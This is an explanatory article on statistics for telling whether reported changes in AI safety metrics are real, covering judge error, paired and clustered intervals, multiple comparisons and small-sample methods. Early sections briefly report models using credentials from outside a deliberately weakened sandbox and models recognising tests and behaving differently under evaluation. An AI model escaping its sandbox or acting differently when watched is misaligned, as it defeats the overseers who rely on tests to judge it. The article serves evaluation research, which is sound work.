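# Telling whether a measured change in AI safety metrics is real

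## What a reported safety improvement is, and which errors can produce it

An AI safety metric is a number that summarizes how an AI model behaved in a test for harmful conduct. A common one is the share of dangerous requests that a chatbot complied with. Developers compute these metrics before they release a model, compare them with the previous model's, and publish the comparison in a system card, the technical document that accompanies a release. Readers want to know whether the new model is safer, but the numbers can differ for many reasons besides a change in the model.

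When staff at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, call a model "safer than its predecessor", they mean that "it scored better on a set of evals someone built", according to the company's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026). "Evals" is short for evaluations, and Anthropic uses "safety evaluation" to mean one that measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as opposed to its skill at some task. The comparison does not always favour the new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the results of the company's standard safety evaluations as "mixed" compared with the predecessor.

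Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic put several models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and gave them more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and the older Mythos 5.1 in 21%. The gap between 3.1% and 3.3% is about four scenarios, too few to show a real difference. The fall from 21% to 3.1%, roughly 380 scenarios against 56, is far too large to be chance. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, so some of the fall may be specific to the test and not reflect how the model behaves in general.

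### From a prompt to a claim

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends reading AI evaluations the way biologists read laboratory papers, by asking what the experimenters actually measured and which claims that supports. Answering these questions means following a result from its beginning, which is easier with an invented example.

Suppose a developer sends the same 500 requests for dangerous help to an old model and a new one, and collects one response per request from each model. Another AI model, the judge, reads every response and labels it harmful or harmless. It labels 60 of the old model's responses harmful (12%) and 45 of the new model's (9%). The developer announces that the rate of harmful responses fell by three percentage points, or a quarter of the old rate. Later sections each apply one correction to these figures.

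Error can enter before either model is run, because the 500 prompts may poorly represent the requests that matter. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) checked the ten prompts on political activities in a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts against OpenAI's usage policy. Complying with one of the ten would clearly break the policy, but seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless, so a model could lose marks for answering an innocent question. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that 27% of the 445 benchmark papers reviewed by Bean and colleagues chose at least some of their items by convenience. Even well-chosen prompts are only one sample of the many possible ones, and a different 500 would give a different count.

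The model's responses are another source of error. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. Responses also depend on settings, such as the standing instructions that precede a conversation or the temperature, which controls how random the wording is. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports the company's warning that results can shift with the order of the answer options in a multiple-choice test. If the developer changed anything like this between testing the old model and the new one, the score could change even if the two models are equally safe.

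The judge then turns text into labels and gets some of them wrong. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examines how much this matters. Messing had three AI judges label 141 prompt-response pairs under several wordings of the instructions, then split the variance of the average score by source. The pairs came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark published by the non-profit MLCommons. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreement between judges over particular items accounted for another 16.7%. The wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5%.

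A rule turns the labels into a score, and the choice of rule can affect the score more than anything else does. Researchers who test jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse) usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which the judge counts the attack as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper that reported a rate of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for a rival. The paper's own method collected 392 responses for each goal and submitted the most promising one, while the rival had a single response, so the two rates measure different things. If each attempt at a goal has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 attempts will succeed with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

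Sometimes the developer then uses a formula or a fitted curve to convert the score into another metric, such as a forecast of harmful responses per million conversations. Any error in the curve passes into the result.

The last step is the claim, where somebody also decides which scores to publish. Messing calculates that if a developer tests K variants of a model and reports the best, luck alone inflates the result by the expected maximum of K random draws times the standard deviation of the noise. Other researchers found that Meta had tried 27 private versions of Llama 4 on the ranking site Chatbot Arena. For 27 variants, the inflation is about two standard deviations.

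### Error that more prompts remove, and error that stays

The *target quantity*, which statisticians call the estimand, is the rate or score one wants to know. The *estimate* is the value the test gives. In the example, the target might be the share of all requests of this kind to which the new model would respond harmfully, and the estimate is 9%. When measuring the target directly is impossible or impractical, evaluators measure a *proxy metric* instead. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), safety scores are proxies in two ways, because a set of prompts stands in for the idea of safety and a number then stands in for the responses. *Conversion error* is the difference between a converted value and the value that measuring the target directly would have given.

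*Sampling error* is the error that comes from which prompts the developer happened to use and which responses the model happened to give. It raises the score in some runs and lowers it in others, and it averages to zero over many runs. *Bias* is the error that remains after averaging over many repetitions of the test. A *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a procedure that captures the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. The textbook interval for a rate accounts only for sampling error.

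The difference between random and systematic error matters most when tests are large. For a rate p measured on n independent prompts, the typical size of the sampling error is √(p(1−p)/n). For the old model's 12% on 500 prompts, this is 1.45 points, and the 95% interval (1.96 times that on either side) runs from about 9.2% to 14.8%. With 50,000 prompts, the interval would be a tenth as wide, from 11.7% to 12.3%. Suppose the judge's mistakes add two points on average, so that the true harmful share is 10%. The first interval contains the true share but the second doesn't, because adding prompts reduces the sampling error without correcting the judge's mistakes.

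Messing found this effect in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better response. He built 95% intervals from the verdicts of one AI judge with one wording of its instructions. The intervals performed reasonably well at 100 comparisons per sample, but at 2,000 they covered the true value only 78% of the time. He used the average over three judges and five wordings as the true value, so the 78% figure does not account for mistakes that all three judges share. His method also cannot detect missing prompts. In his example, a toxicity test without coded hate speech gives precise but incomplete results. A score that comes out the same on every run therefore proves little, because, as *EvalSafetyGap* points out, a benchmark can reproduce its score while covering too little of what it is supposed to measure.

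### What the three points are made of

The difference between two models' scores is a sum:

**observed change = true change + sampling error + effect of changed test conditions + judge error + other conversion error**

Each term on the right is a difference between the models. For instance, "judge error" means the judge's net error on the new model minus its net error on the old one. The equation always holds because each error is defined as the gap between one stage of the measurement and the next. The last term is zero if the target is the harmful share on prompts like these. If the target is harm among real users, the last term includes the gap between the test score and that harm.

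In the example, the left side is −3 points, and the test gives no other equation to separate the terms on the right. The true change could be −3, with the other terms at zero. It could be zero, with luck accounting for two points of the drop and a judge that misses the new model's style of harmful answer accounting for the third. It could also be −6, with the errors hiding half of the improvement.

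Subtracting one result from the other removes any error they share. Suppose 40 of the 500 prompts are so badly written that every model answers them and the judge flags every answer. These prompts add eight percentage points to both rates, so they don't change the difference. Error from the choice of prompts also partly cancels if both models are tested on the same ones. Randomness in the responses does not cancel, because each model produces its own responses.

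If a judge makes errors at the same rates for both models, it shrinks real changes but does not, on average, create a change where none exists. Let s be the share of truly harmful responses that it flags (its sensitivity), f the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake (one minus its specificity), and p the true harmful share. The flagged share is then, on average, s·p + f·(1−p), so the difference between the two models' flagged shares is, on average, (s − f) times the true change. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, a true fall of 3 points shows up on average as a fall of 2.55 points.

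A judge that errs differently on two models can make one look safer when it isn't. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which exactly half of the attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. On average, the judge would report attack success rates of 46% for one system and 60% for the other. The figures imply that it flags 76% of harmful and 16% of harmless responses from the first system, but 90% and 30% from the second. Andriushchenko and colleagues, whom the paper cites, noticed a similar problem with real models. Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of responding safely that their judges often mistook for harm, a mistake that was rare with other models. Evaluators can estimate such errors and correct for them if they have some responses with trusted labels.

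The effects of test conditions cancel if the conditions are the same for both models, but this is hard to arrange. Anthropic scored transcripts from its behavioural audits for signs that a model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 showed such signs, against 35% for Mythos 5.1. Even if the developer holds the prompts, settings and judge fixed, this difference means that the two models in effect took different tests. cheema rightly complains that Anthropic published almost nothing on how far, or in which direction, this awareness changes behaviour, which the percentages do not show. One also cannot subtract the eight-point rise in awareness from the 18-point fall in escapes, because the audits and the sandbox scenarios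 are separate exercises.

It is uncertain whether recognising a test makes a model behave better, as one would expect, or worse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models with high rates of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about the evaluation instead of the task. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases.

### Three questions behind one number

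People who ask whether a safety score "really" improved may be asking any of three questions. The same data can be enough to answer yes to one but not enough to answer another.

*Did the score change on these prompts?* In one run, the judge flagged 60 of the old model's responses and 45 of the new model's. If the same 500 prompts were run again with the judge and conditions fixed, only randomness in the responses could keep the new model from scoring lower again.

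*Would it change on similar prompts?* The uncertainty is larger here because the result also depends on which prompts happened to be selected. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates the two questions as "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". In *New Report*, a summary of its 2026 guidance on evaluation statistics, NIST warns that two models may differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. Developers usually want to draw conclusions about requests in general, so the wider uncertainty is normally the right one to report. Because the invented test has only one response per prompt, its data cannot show how much of the variation comes from the prompts and how much from the model's own inconsistency.

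An interval around a test score cannot show whether harm in use changed. Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to a drug trial in which 65% of patients survive three years on a new treatment and 40% on the old. Statistics can establish that the survival difference would hold for other patients, but calling the new drug "superior" also requires a judgement about things the survival rates do not measure, such as side effects. Calling a model "safer" requires the same kind of judgement. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals, but Anthropic regards such a refusal to a user in crisis as a failure in itself.

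Test scores still give some information about how models behave in use. In the study of warnings, OpenAI found that models with better test scores also tended to do better in production, although the rates in the two settings differed. This is one developer's result on one kind of behaviour. If it held for the invented models, it would be a reason to expect the new one to do less harm than the old, but not to expect a quarter less.

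## Confidence intervals for the difference between two models

In the hypothetical test, the judge flagged 12% of the old model's responses and 9% of the new one's. Telling whether this three-point drop is more than luck requires the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of its sampling error. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured change. If it contains zero, luck alone could plausibly have produced the change.

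Miller (2024) collected these formulas, which are much older than language models, for AI evaluations in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Most later work on the subject extends or tests that paper. Miller treats the prompts in a test as random draws from a large, unseen pool of similar prompts, so the intervals apply to such prompts in general. The intervals don't account for uncertainty in the judge's labels. In two applications, one of them a safety benchmark, Messing found that these simple standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that also allowed for the choice of judge and wording.

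### Two separate rates

By the previous section's formula, √(p(1−p)/n), the standard error is 1.45 points for the old model's rate and 1.28 for the new one's. If the two models had answered separate sets of prompts, their errors would be independent, and the squares of the standard errors would add:

**SE(unpaired) = √(SE_old² + SE_new²) = √(1.45² + 1.28²) = 1.94 points**

The change is −3.0 points, plus or minus 3.8, so the interval runs from −6.8 to +0.8. The interval contains zero, so on this calculation the developer cannot claim an improvement. The formula relies on a bell-curve approximation that fails for small tests and for rates close to zero. Later sections cover methods for those cases.

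### Pairing the results prompt by prompt

But the two models answered the same 500 prompts, so subtracting prompt by prompt cancels the error they share from the choice of prompts. Each prompt's difference is −1 if the judge flagged only the old model's response, +1 if it flagged only the new model's, and 0 otherwise. The average difference is still −3 points, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √500.

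Suppose the judge flagged both models on 30 prompts, only the old model on 30, only the new model on 15, and neither on the remaining 425. The variance of the differences depends only on the prompts where the labels disagree:

**variance = (30 + 15)/500 − 0.03² = 0.0891**

**SE(paired) = √(0.0891/500) = 1.33 points**

The change is now −3.0 ± 2.6 points, so the interval, from −5.6 to −0.4, excludes zero. The developer would need about twice as many prompts to get the same precision from separate sets.

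Another check uses only the 45 prompts on which the labels disagree. If the models were equally safe, each of these would be like a fair coin toss, and 45 tosses split 30 to 15 or more unevenly only 3.6% of the time. This is McNemar's test, a version of the sign test for yes-or-no results. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows that the sign test, the formula for paired differences and the bootstrap (which recomputes the result on many random resamples of the prompts) give nearly the same answer in large samples.

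A reader cannot work out the paired interval from the published rates, because the interval depends on how many prompts were flagged for both models. With the same totals of 60 and 45, the margin would be only 1.5 points if the judge had flagged the old model on every prompt where it flagged the new one, and 4.0 points if it had never flagged both models on the same prompt. Readers who have only the published rates can use Wang's rule of thumb that the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. The rule is based on comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models, and it amounts to assuming that the two models' results correlate at about 0.5. In the example they correlate at 0.53, so the rule works well, giving a margin of 2.8 points. But all of Wang's data come from tests of whether answers are correct, and nobody has shown that refusals follow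 the same pattern.

### Overlapping error bars

Reports often print an error bar for each model and leave readers to compare them. In the example, the bars run from 9.2% to 14.8% for the old model and from 6.5% to 11.5% for the new one. The bars overlap, but the paired interval for the difference excludes zero.

Requiring that two models' error bars not overlap is too strict a test for a difference. The bars separate only when the gap between the scores exceeds the sum of their half-widths, here about 5.4 points, and two independent errors seldom reach their extremes in opposite directions at once. An unpaired comparison needs a gap of only 3.8 points, and the paired one needs 2.6. With two independent bars of equal length, the no-overlap rule reports a difference about 0.6% of the time when none exists, instead of the intended 5%, and it misses many real differences.

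Researchers still use the overlap rule. *XREPOTEST* (2026), a benchmark of how well models write software tests, counts leading models as distinguishable if their intervals do not overlap with the runner-up's. This rule is strict, so a gap that passes it is probably real if the intervals are sound, but a real gap can also fail it. *XREPOTEST* also reports McNemar's test on pairs of models, which tests the difference directly.

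### Prompts that resemble one another

Developers can build a large test with little effort by writing each scenario once and rewording it. Suppose the 500 prompts are 100 scenarios in five wordings each. A model that refuses one wording will probably refuse the others, so five wordings provide less information than five unrelated prompts would. Statisticians call each group of related prompts a cluster.

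Miller's formula for this case adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them. Writing d for the difference on one prompt and d̄ for the average difference:

**SE(paired, clustered) = (1/n) × √( Σ over clusters [ Σ within cluster (d − d̄) ]² )**

When results within a cluster are unrelated, their deviations tend to cancel, and the formula gives roughly the ordinary standard error. When the results move together, the deviations add up and the standard error is larger. For clusters of m prompts whose differences correlate at ρ, the increase is a factor of √(1 + (m−1)ρ). With five wordings per cluster and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is √2.2, or 1.48, so the standard error rises from 1.33 to 1.98 points. The change is then −3.0 ± 3.9 points, an interval from −6.9 to +0.9, which again contains zero.

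The conclusion has reversed twice without any change in the counts, but the developer is not free to pick the most convenient of the three intervals. The unpaired interval ignores information that the test collected, and the paired interval treats the 500 prompts as unrelated when they are related. If the claim is about scenarios in general, the clustered interval is the right one, and any correlation above about 0.08, not just one as high as 0.3, would bring zero back into it.

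Clustering matters much more on some tests than on others. Using results from Anthropic models, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which contains each maths question in several languages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested the growth formula against repeated draws from real results. One benchmark was GSM-Symbolic, where each school maths problem is a variant of a template. Scores on 100 problems from 100 different templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from draw to draw. With ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points, but ordinary 95% intervals were about as wide as before, so they contained the true score only 51% of the time.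 Variants of one template correlated at about 0.74, so going from five variants per template to ten reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, tasks from the same code repository typically correlated at under 0.04.

These correlations describe one model's scores. Comparing two models requires the correlation of the paired differences, which may well be lower because pairing has already removed any difficulty that a scenario poses to both models. Neither Miller nor Qiu measured this correlation on a safety test. A developer can calculate it from its own results or estimate it in advance from earlier models. Qiu found that the results of three earlier systems on SWE-bench were enough to predict how much clustering would widen the spread for a typical new system. Miller's formula also becomes unreliable if a test has only a handful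 of clusters. The next section covers methods for that case.

### More responses or more prompts

The intervals so far combine the luck of the prompts with the luck of the responses, which Wang calls data noise and prediction noise. With K responses per prompt from each model, averaged for each prompt before the models are compared, they combine as follows:

**SE² = (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / n**

Here ω² is the variance across prompts of the true gap between the two models' chances of a harmful response. The terms σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of a single response to a given prompt from each model, averaged over prompts. Sampling more responses per prompt reduces only the contributions of the σ terms, while adding prompts reduces the contributions of all three. Responses to the same prompt form a cluster, so counting them as if they came from new prompts would be a mistake.

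An evaluator who collects two or more responses per prompt can separate the three terms, but leftover response noise makes the prompts look more varied than they are unless the calculation removes it. With five responses per question on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, Wang's estimates of the prompt variance were off by around 70% before this correction. Evaluators also get a poor estimate of response noise if they run the whole test several times and take the standard deviation of the final scores. In Wang's simulated example with 100 questions and five runs, an estimate built from the individual questions had about 1/500 of the variance of one built from the final scores.

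How large the two kinds of noise are depends on the test. Wang found that response noise was usually the larger in paired comparisons:

- On MATH500, the standard error due to the choice of questions was typically less than half of that due to the responses.
- On SWE-bench Verified, for two models in training that started from the same checkpoint, it was about a sixth. Averaging 36 responses per question would therefore cut the total standard error to about a quarter.
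- On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models scoring around 50% needs a gap of 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired comparison and 8 points in a paired one. With pairing and averaging together, 2 to 4 points are enough.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) shows how much response noise can affect the score from a single run, using 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models. Scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, so a reported gain of two or three points could be noise.

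Whether evaluators should collect many responses to each prompt depends on whether they can get more prompts. Suppose that the prompts are unrelated to one another and that, as on MATH500, the choice of prompts contributes half as much to the standard error as the responses do. Collecting ten responses from each model to each of the 500 prompts would narrow the margin from 2.6 points to 1.4. Spreading the same number of responses over 5,000 new prompts would narrow it to 0.8. If the developer kept the original 500 prompts, the margin would never fall below 1.2 points, however many responses it collected.

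*How Low Can You Go* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, gives a formula for the trade-off. If responses to the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, then k of them are worth k/(1 + (k−1)ρ) independent responses, so ten responses with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 3.6. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) likewise finds, for a related statistic, that when the number of responses is fixed and new independent prompts are freely available, the variance is smallest with one response per prompt. Messing compared ways of using a budget on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Asking each question three times led to errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as adding questions first and varying their wording once the questions ran out.

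Collecting repeated responses to each prompt is therefore worthwhile when prompts are scarce, for example because experts must write them or because each one needs an elaborate simulated environment. It is also the right choice for someone who cares only about these particular prompts. In that case ω² drops out of the formula, and, as NIST points out, the ordinary interval is wider than necessary.

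Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce response noise. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it is certain to get each question right or wrong. This eliminates response noise but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. In a second example, lowering the temperature changes the average score from 67% to 75%. Wang found a shift from response noise to question noise in real data from CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise came from responses at a temperature of 0.8 and from questions at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Another objection for safety tests is that users will use the model at its normal temperature.

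### The smallest change a test can find

A true change of exactly 1.96 standard errors would reach significance only about half the time, because the measured change falls below the true one as often as above it. To find a change 80% of the time, the test needs the change to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. This is the minimum detectable change, δ. Rearranging gives Miller's formula for the number of prompts:

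**n = 2.80² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ²**

In Miller's illustration, with ω² equal to 1/9 and no response noise, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 independent questions. If the number of questions is fixed, one can instead solve for δ, the minimum detectable change. For a test of 198 questions with substantial response noise, collecting ten responses per question instead of one lowers δ from 13.2 points to 7.5.

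In the example, the developer used one response per prompt, and the bracket in the formula equals the variance of the paired differences, 0.0891. The table below gives the minimum detectable change for each of the three calculations and the number of prompts each would need to detect a true change of three points 80% of the time.

| Treatment of the results | Standard error | Minimum detectable change with 500 prompts | Prompts needed to find 3 points |
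|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 1.94 points | 5.4 points | about 1,640 |
| Paired, prompts unrelated | 1.33 points | 3.7 points | about 780 |
| Paired, five wordings per scenario | 1.98 points | 5.5 points | about 1,710 (342 scenarios) |

The test was too small to reliably detect the change the developer announced. Even with 500 unrelated prompts, a true fall of three points would reach significance only about 61% of the time. A significant result from a small test is also weak evidence about the size of the change, because significant results from tests with low power overstate it. If the true fall were one point, the paired test would show a significant improvement about 11% of the time, and the measured fall would be at least 2.6 points each time.

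Some papers now report their detection limits. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a search for biases that language models do not mention, lists the minimum detectable effect for several sample sizes and gives confidence intervals for the effects it found. The 52 biases it detected averaged 3.4 points, but the intervals for 17 of them include zero, possibly because the intervals use a method for independent samples while the power calculation is for McNemar's paired test.

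Low power also matters when a developer reports that safety did *not* change. A finding of "no significant difference" only means that the interval contains zero, and a wide interval may also contain differences large enough to matter. In the clustered version of the example, the interval runs from an improvement of 6.9 points to a deterioration of 0.9. To claim that two models are equally safe, one has to choose in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then show that the true difference is smaller. The usual method, a pair of one-sided tests, checks whether the whole 90% interval lies within that margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which compares models before and after compression, sets the margin at two points of accuracy and rules out treating a failure to find a difference as proof of equivalence. With the same margin, the clustered example shows neither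 a difference nor equivalence, since its 90% interval runs from −6.3 to +0.3.

In a very large test, even a trivial change can be statistically significant. In Wang's example, one model answers each question correctly 61% of the time and another 60%. With enough responses, we can be sure the difference is real, but we still have to judge whether one percentage point matters.

### Many metrics and many models

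A system card may contain dozens of metrics, and any of them can appear to improve by chance. Suppose a developer compares two equally safe models on 20 independent metrics and tests each at the 5% level. The chance that at least one shows a significant change is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Half of these false changes look like improvements, so the chance of at least one false improvement is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. If the metrics tend to move together, the chance is smaller but usually still too large to ignore.

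The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 metrics each needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing had changed. The correction keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%, but it misses many real changes. Holm's procedure, from 1979, gives the same guarantee and misses fewer. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, then 0.05/18 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

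Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 procedure controls the expected share of false findings among all declared findings. To keep that share at or below 5% across 20 tests, one takes the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × 0.05/20, and declares the k results with the smallest p-values to be findings. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation.

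Suppose the five smallest of the 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.0026, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.025, and the others are all above 0.1. Without correction, the developer would announce five changes. Bonferroni's correction leaves one significant, Holm's leaves two, and Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure leaves four. The paired comparison of the harmful-response rates gives a p-value of roughly 0.025. If that improvement were in one of 20 metrics the developer had checked, it would not be significant after any of these corrections, even if the 500 prompts were unrelated.

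Holm's procedure suits a developer who wants to claim that particular metrics improved, because every such claim should be true. It is less suitable for detecting deteriorations, because missing a real one may do more harm than a false alarm. A developer checking for deteriorations can reasonably use the more lenient procedure, or none, and then use new prompts to retest every metric that looks worse.

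The correction has to cover every comparison made, including those left out of the report. Chandrahas (2026) used *evalci*, a software library for these calculations, to reanalyse the published MMLU scores of nine models. A ranking of nine models implies 36 pairwise comparisons. After Holm's correction for all 36, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, even though the test has 14,042 questions. These three gaps were between 0.8 and 1.3 points, and each would have been significant at the 5% level on its own by the unpaired formula. Chandrahas could not pair the results because only the overall scores were available. A paired analysis might have found some of these gaps significant.

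*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's approach to more than two models answering the same questions. It treats each score as the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the model, an effect of the question and noise. The first step is a single test for any difference among the models. Pairs are compared, with a correction for multiple comparisons, only if that test finds a difference. With two models, this reduces to Miller's paired comparison. In simulations with four equally good models, uncorrected tests of the six pairs produced at least one false difference 19% of the time, compared with 4% with Bonferroni's correction and 5% with the single overall test.

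Mandujano Reyes then compared six real models, which scored between 23.8% and 29.1% on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Of the 15 pairs, five differed significantly before correction and three after it. One of those three narrowly missed the cut-off of 0.0033, with a p-value of 0.0034, when Mandujano Reyes fitted a mixed model, which estimates the variation between subjects and between questions together with the differences between the models. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) also recommend models of this family in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the NIST guidance on evaluation statistics. In NIST's trial on 22 language models, the statistical models gave narrower intervals than simple averages did, but relied on stronger assumptions about the data.

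## Small samples and grouped data: exact, bootstrap and Bayesian methods

Suppose 20 of the 500 prompts ask for help with biological weapons, and the developer reports them as a separate category. The judge flags one of the new model's 20 responses, a rate of 5%. The textbook formula gives a 95% interval of 5% ± 9.6 points, which starts at −4.6%, although a rate cannot be negative.

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve even if the individual results do not. Twenty yes-or-no results are too few for this when the rate is near zero. If the true rate is 5%, the judge will flag no responses in 36% of such tests, one in 38%, two in 19%, and three or more in the rest. The formula also estimates the standard error from the same few results, so a count that is low by luck makes the interval too short,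 and a count of zero gives it no width. In this example, the 95% interval contains the true rate only 64% of the time.

A bigger test does not help if harmful responses are rare enough. The interval extends below zero whenever the judge flags one, two or three responses, whether the test has 20 prompts or 500.

### Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals

Wilson's interval, from 1927, keeps the bell curve but changes how the standard error enters. It contains every true rate that would put the observed rate within 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error comes from the candidate true rate and not from the observed one. For an observed rate p̂ on n prompts, with z = 1.96, the ends are:

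**[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z√( p̂(1−p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)**

The interval is centred on the rate calculated after adding about two harmful and two harmless responses to the data, so it never shrinks to a single point or extends outside 0 to 100%.

Clopper and Pearson's interval, from 1934, drops the bell curve and uses the exact probabilities of each count. If the judge flags k responses, the upper end is the rate p_U at which k or fewer would occur just 2.5% of the time, and the lower end is the rate p_L at which k or more would:

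**Σ from i=0 to k of C(n,i) p_U^i (1−p_U)^(n−i) = 0.025**

**Σ from i=k to n of C(n,i) p_L^i (1−p_L)^(n−i) = 0.025**

Here C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i prompts out of n. The table compares both of them with the textbook interval and a Bayesian interval explained below.

| Method | 1 flagged of 20 | 60 flagged of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −4.6% to 14.6% | 9.2% to 14.8% |
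| Wilson | 0.9% to 23.6% | 9.4% to 15.1% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.1% to 24.9% | 9.3% to 15.2% |
| Bayesian, flat prior | 1.2% to 23.8% | 9.4% to 15.1% |

The choice of interval hardly matters with 500 prompts, but with 20 the textbook interval excludes rates between 15% and 24% that the data do not rule out. Clopper and Pearson's interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. It usually does so more often than that, so it is often wider than necessary. Wilson's interval has close to 95% coverage on average over many true rates but can fall short at a particular one. With 20 prompts and a true rate of 5%, Wilson's covers the true rate 92% of the time and Clopper and Pearson's 98%. Clopper and Pearson's is the better choice for showing that a rate lies below a limit, because its coverage is guaranteed to be at least 95%.

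### How often the intervals cover the truth

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured these failures by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for central limit theorem). They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), 80,000 tests in total. They calculated several kinds of interval for every test and counted how often each kind contained the true rate.

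With 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals covered the truth 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did worse. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, also fell short. Wilson's intervals and the Bayesian ones stayed close to the stated level at every size. Bowyer and colleagues repeated the exercise for more complicated tests:

| Simulated test | Covered the truth too rarely | Close to the stated level |
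|---|---|---|
| One model, unrelated questions | normal approximation, bootstrap | Wilson, Bayesian |
| One model, clustered questions | normal approximation with or without clustered standard errors, bootstrap | Bayesian model that includes the clusters |
| Two models, separate results | normal approximation | Bayesian |
| Two models, same questions | paired normal approximation, bootstrap | paired Bayesian |

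Exact methods can instead produce intervals that are too wide. This happened with intervals based on Fisher's exact test for the odds ratio, which is one way of comparing two rates. With three questions per model, 43.5% of these intervals were infinitely wide.

The main simulations favour the Bayesian intervals because they draw the true rates from the same flat distribution that the Bayesian calculation assumes, which guarantees the right average coverage. Bowyer and colleagues also ran more informative simulations in which the two distributions differed, for example with true rates clustered around 17%, which is closer to a typical safety score. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide on small tests, but this error shrank quickly as questions were added, and their coverage generally did not drop below that of the textbook intervals.

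The clustered simulations apply to fewer tests than the table suggests. Their settings imply that the correlation between two questions in the same cluster is almost never below 0.1. That fits tests made of reworded scenarios or template variants, such as GSM-Symbolic, but not SWE-bench Verified, where tasks from the same repository are nearly uncorrelated.

### The bootstrap, step by step

In the version of the example with 100 scenarios in five wordings each, the bootstrap works like this:

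1. Choose the unit to resample. It should be the whole group of results that move together, which here is the scenario and not the single wording.
2. Draw 100 scenarios at random from the 100 in the test, putting each one back after drawing it. Some scenarios come up more than once, and about 37 do not come up at all. Each scenario brings with it both models' labels on all five wordings.
3. Recompute the difference between the two models' rates on this resampled test.
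4. Repeat the draw 10,000 times and sort the differences. The 95% interval runs from the value that cuts off the lowest 2.5% to the value that cuts off the highest 2.5%.

With the correlation of 0.3 assumed earlier, the result would be close to the clustered interval of −6.9 to +0.9 points. Resampling individual wordings would give roughly the unclustered interval of −5.6 to −0.4 points. Resampling the two models separately would lose the pairing between them.

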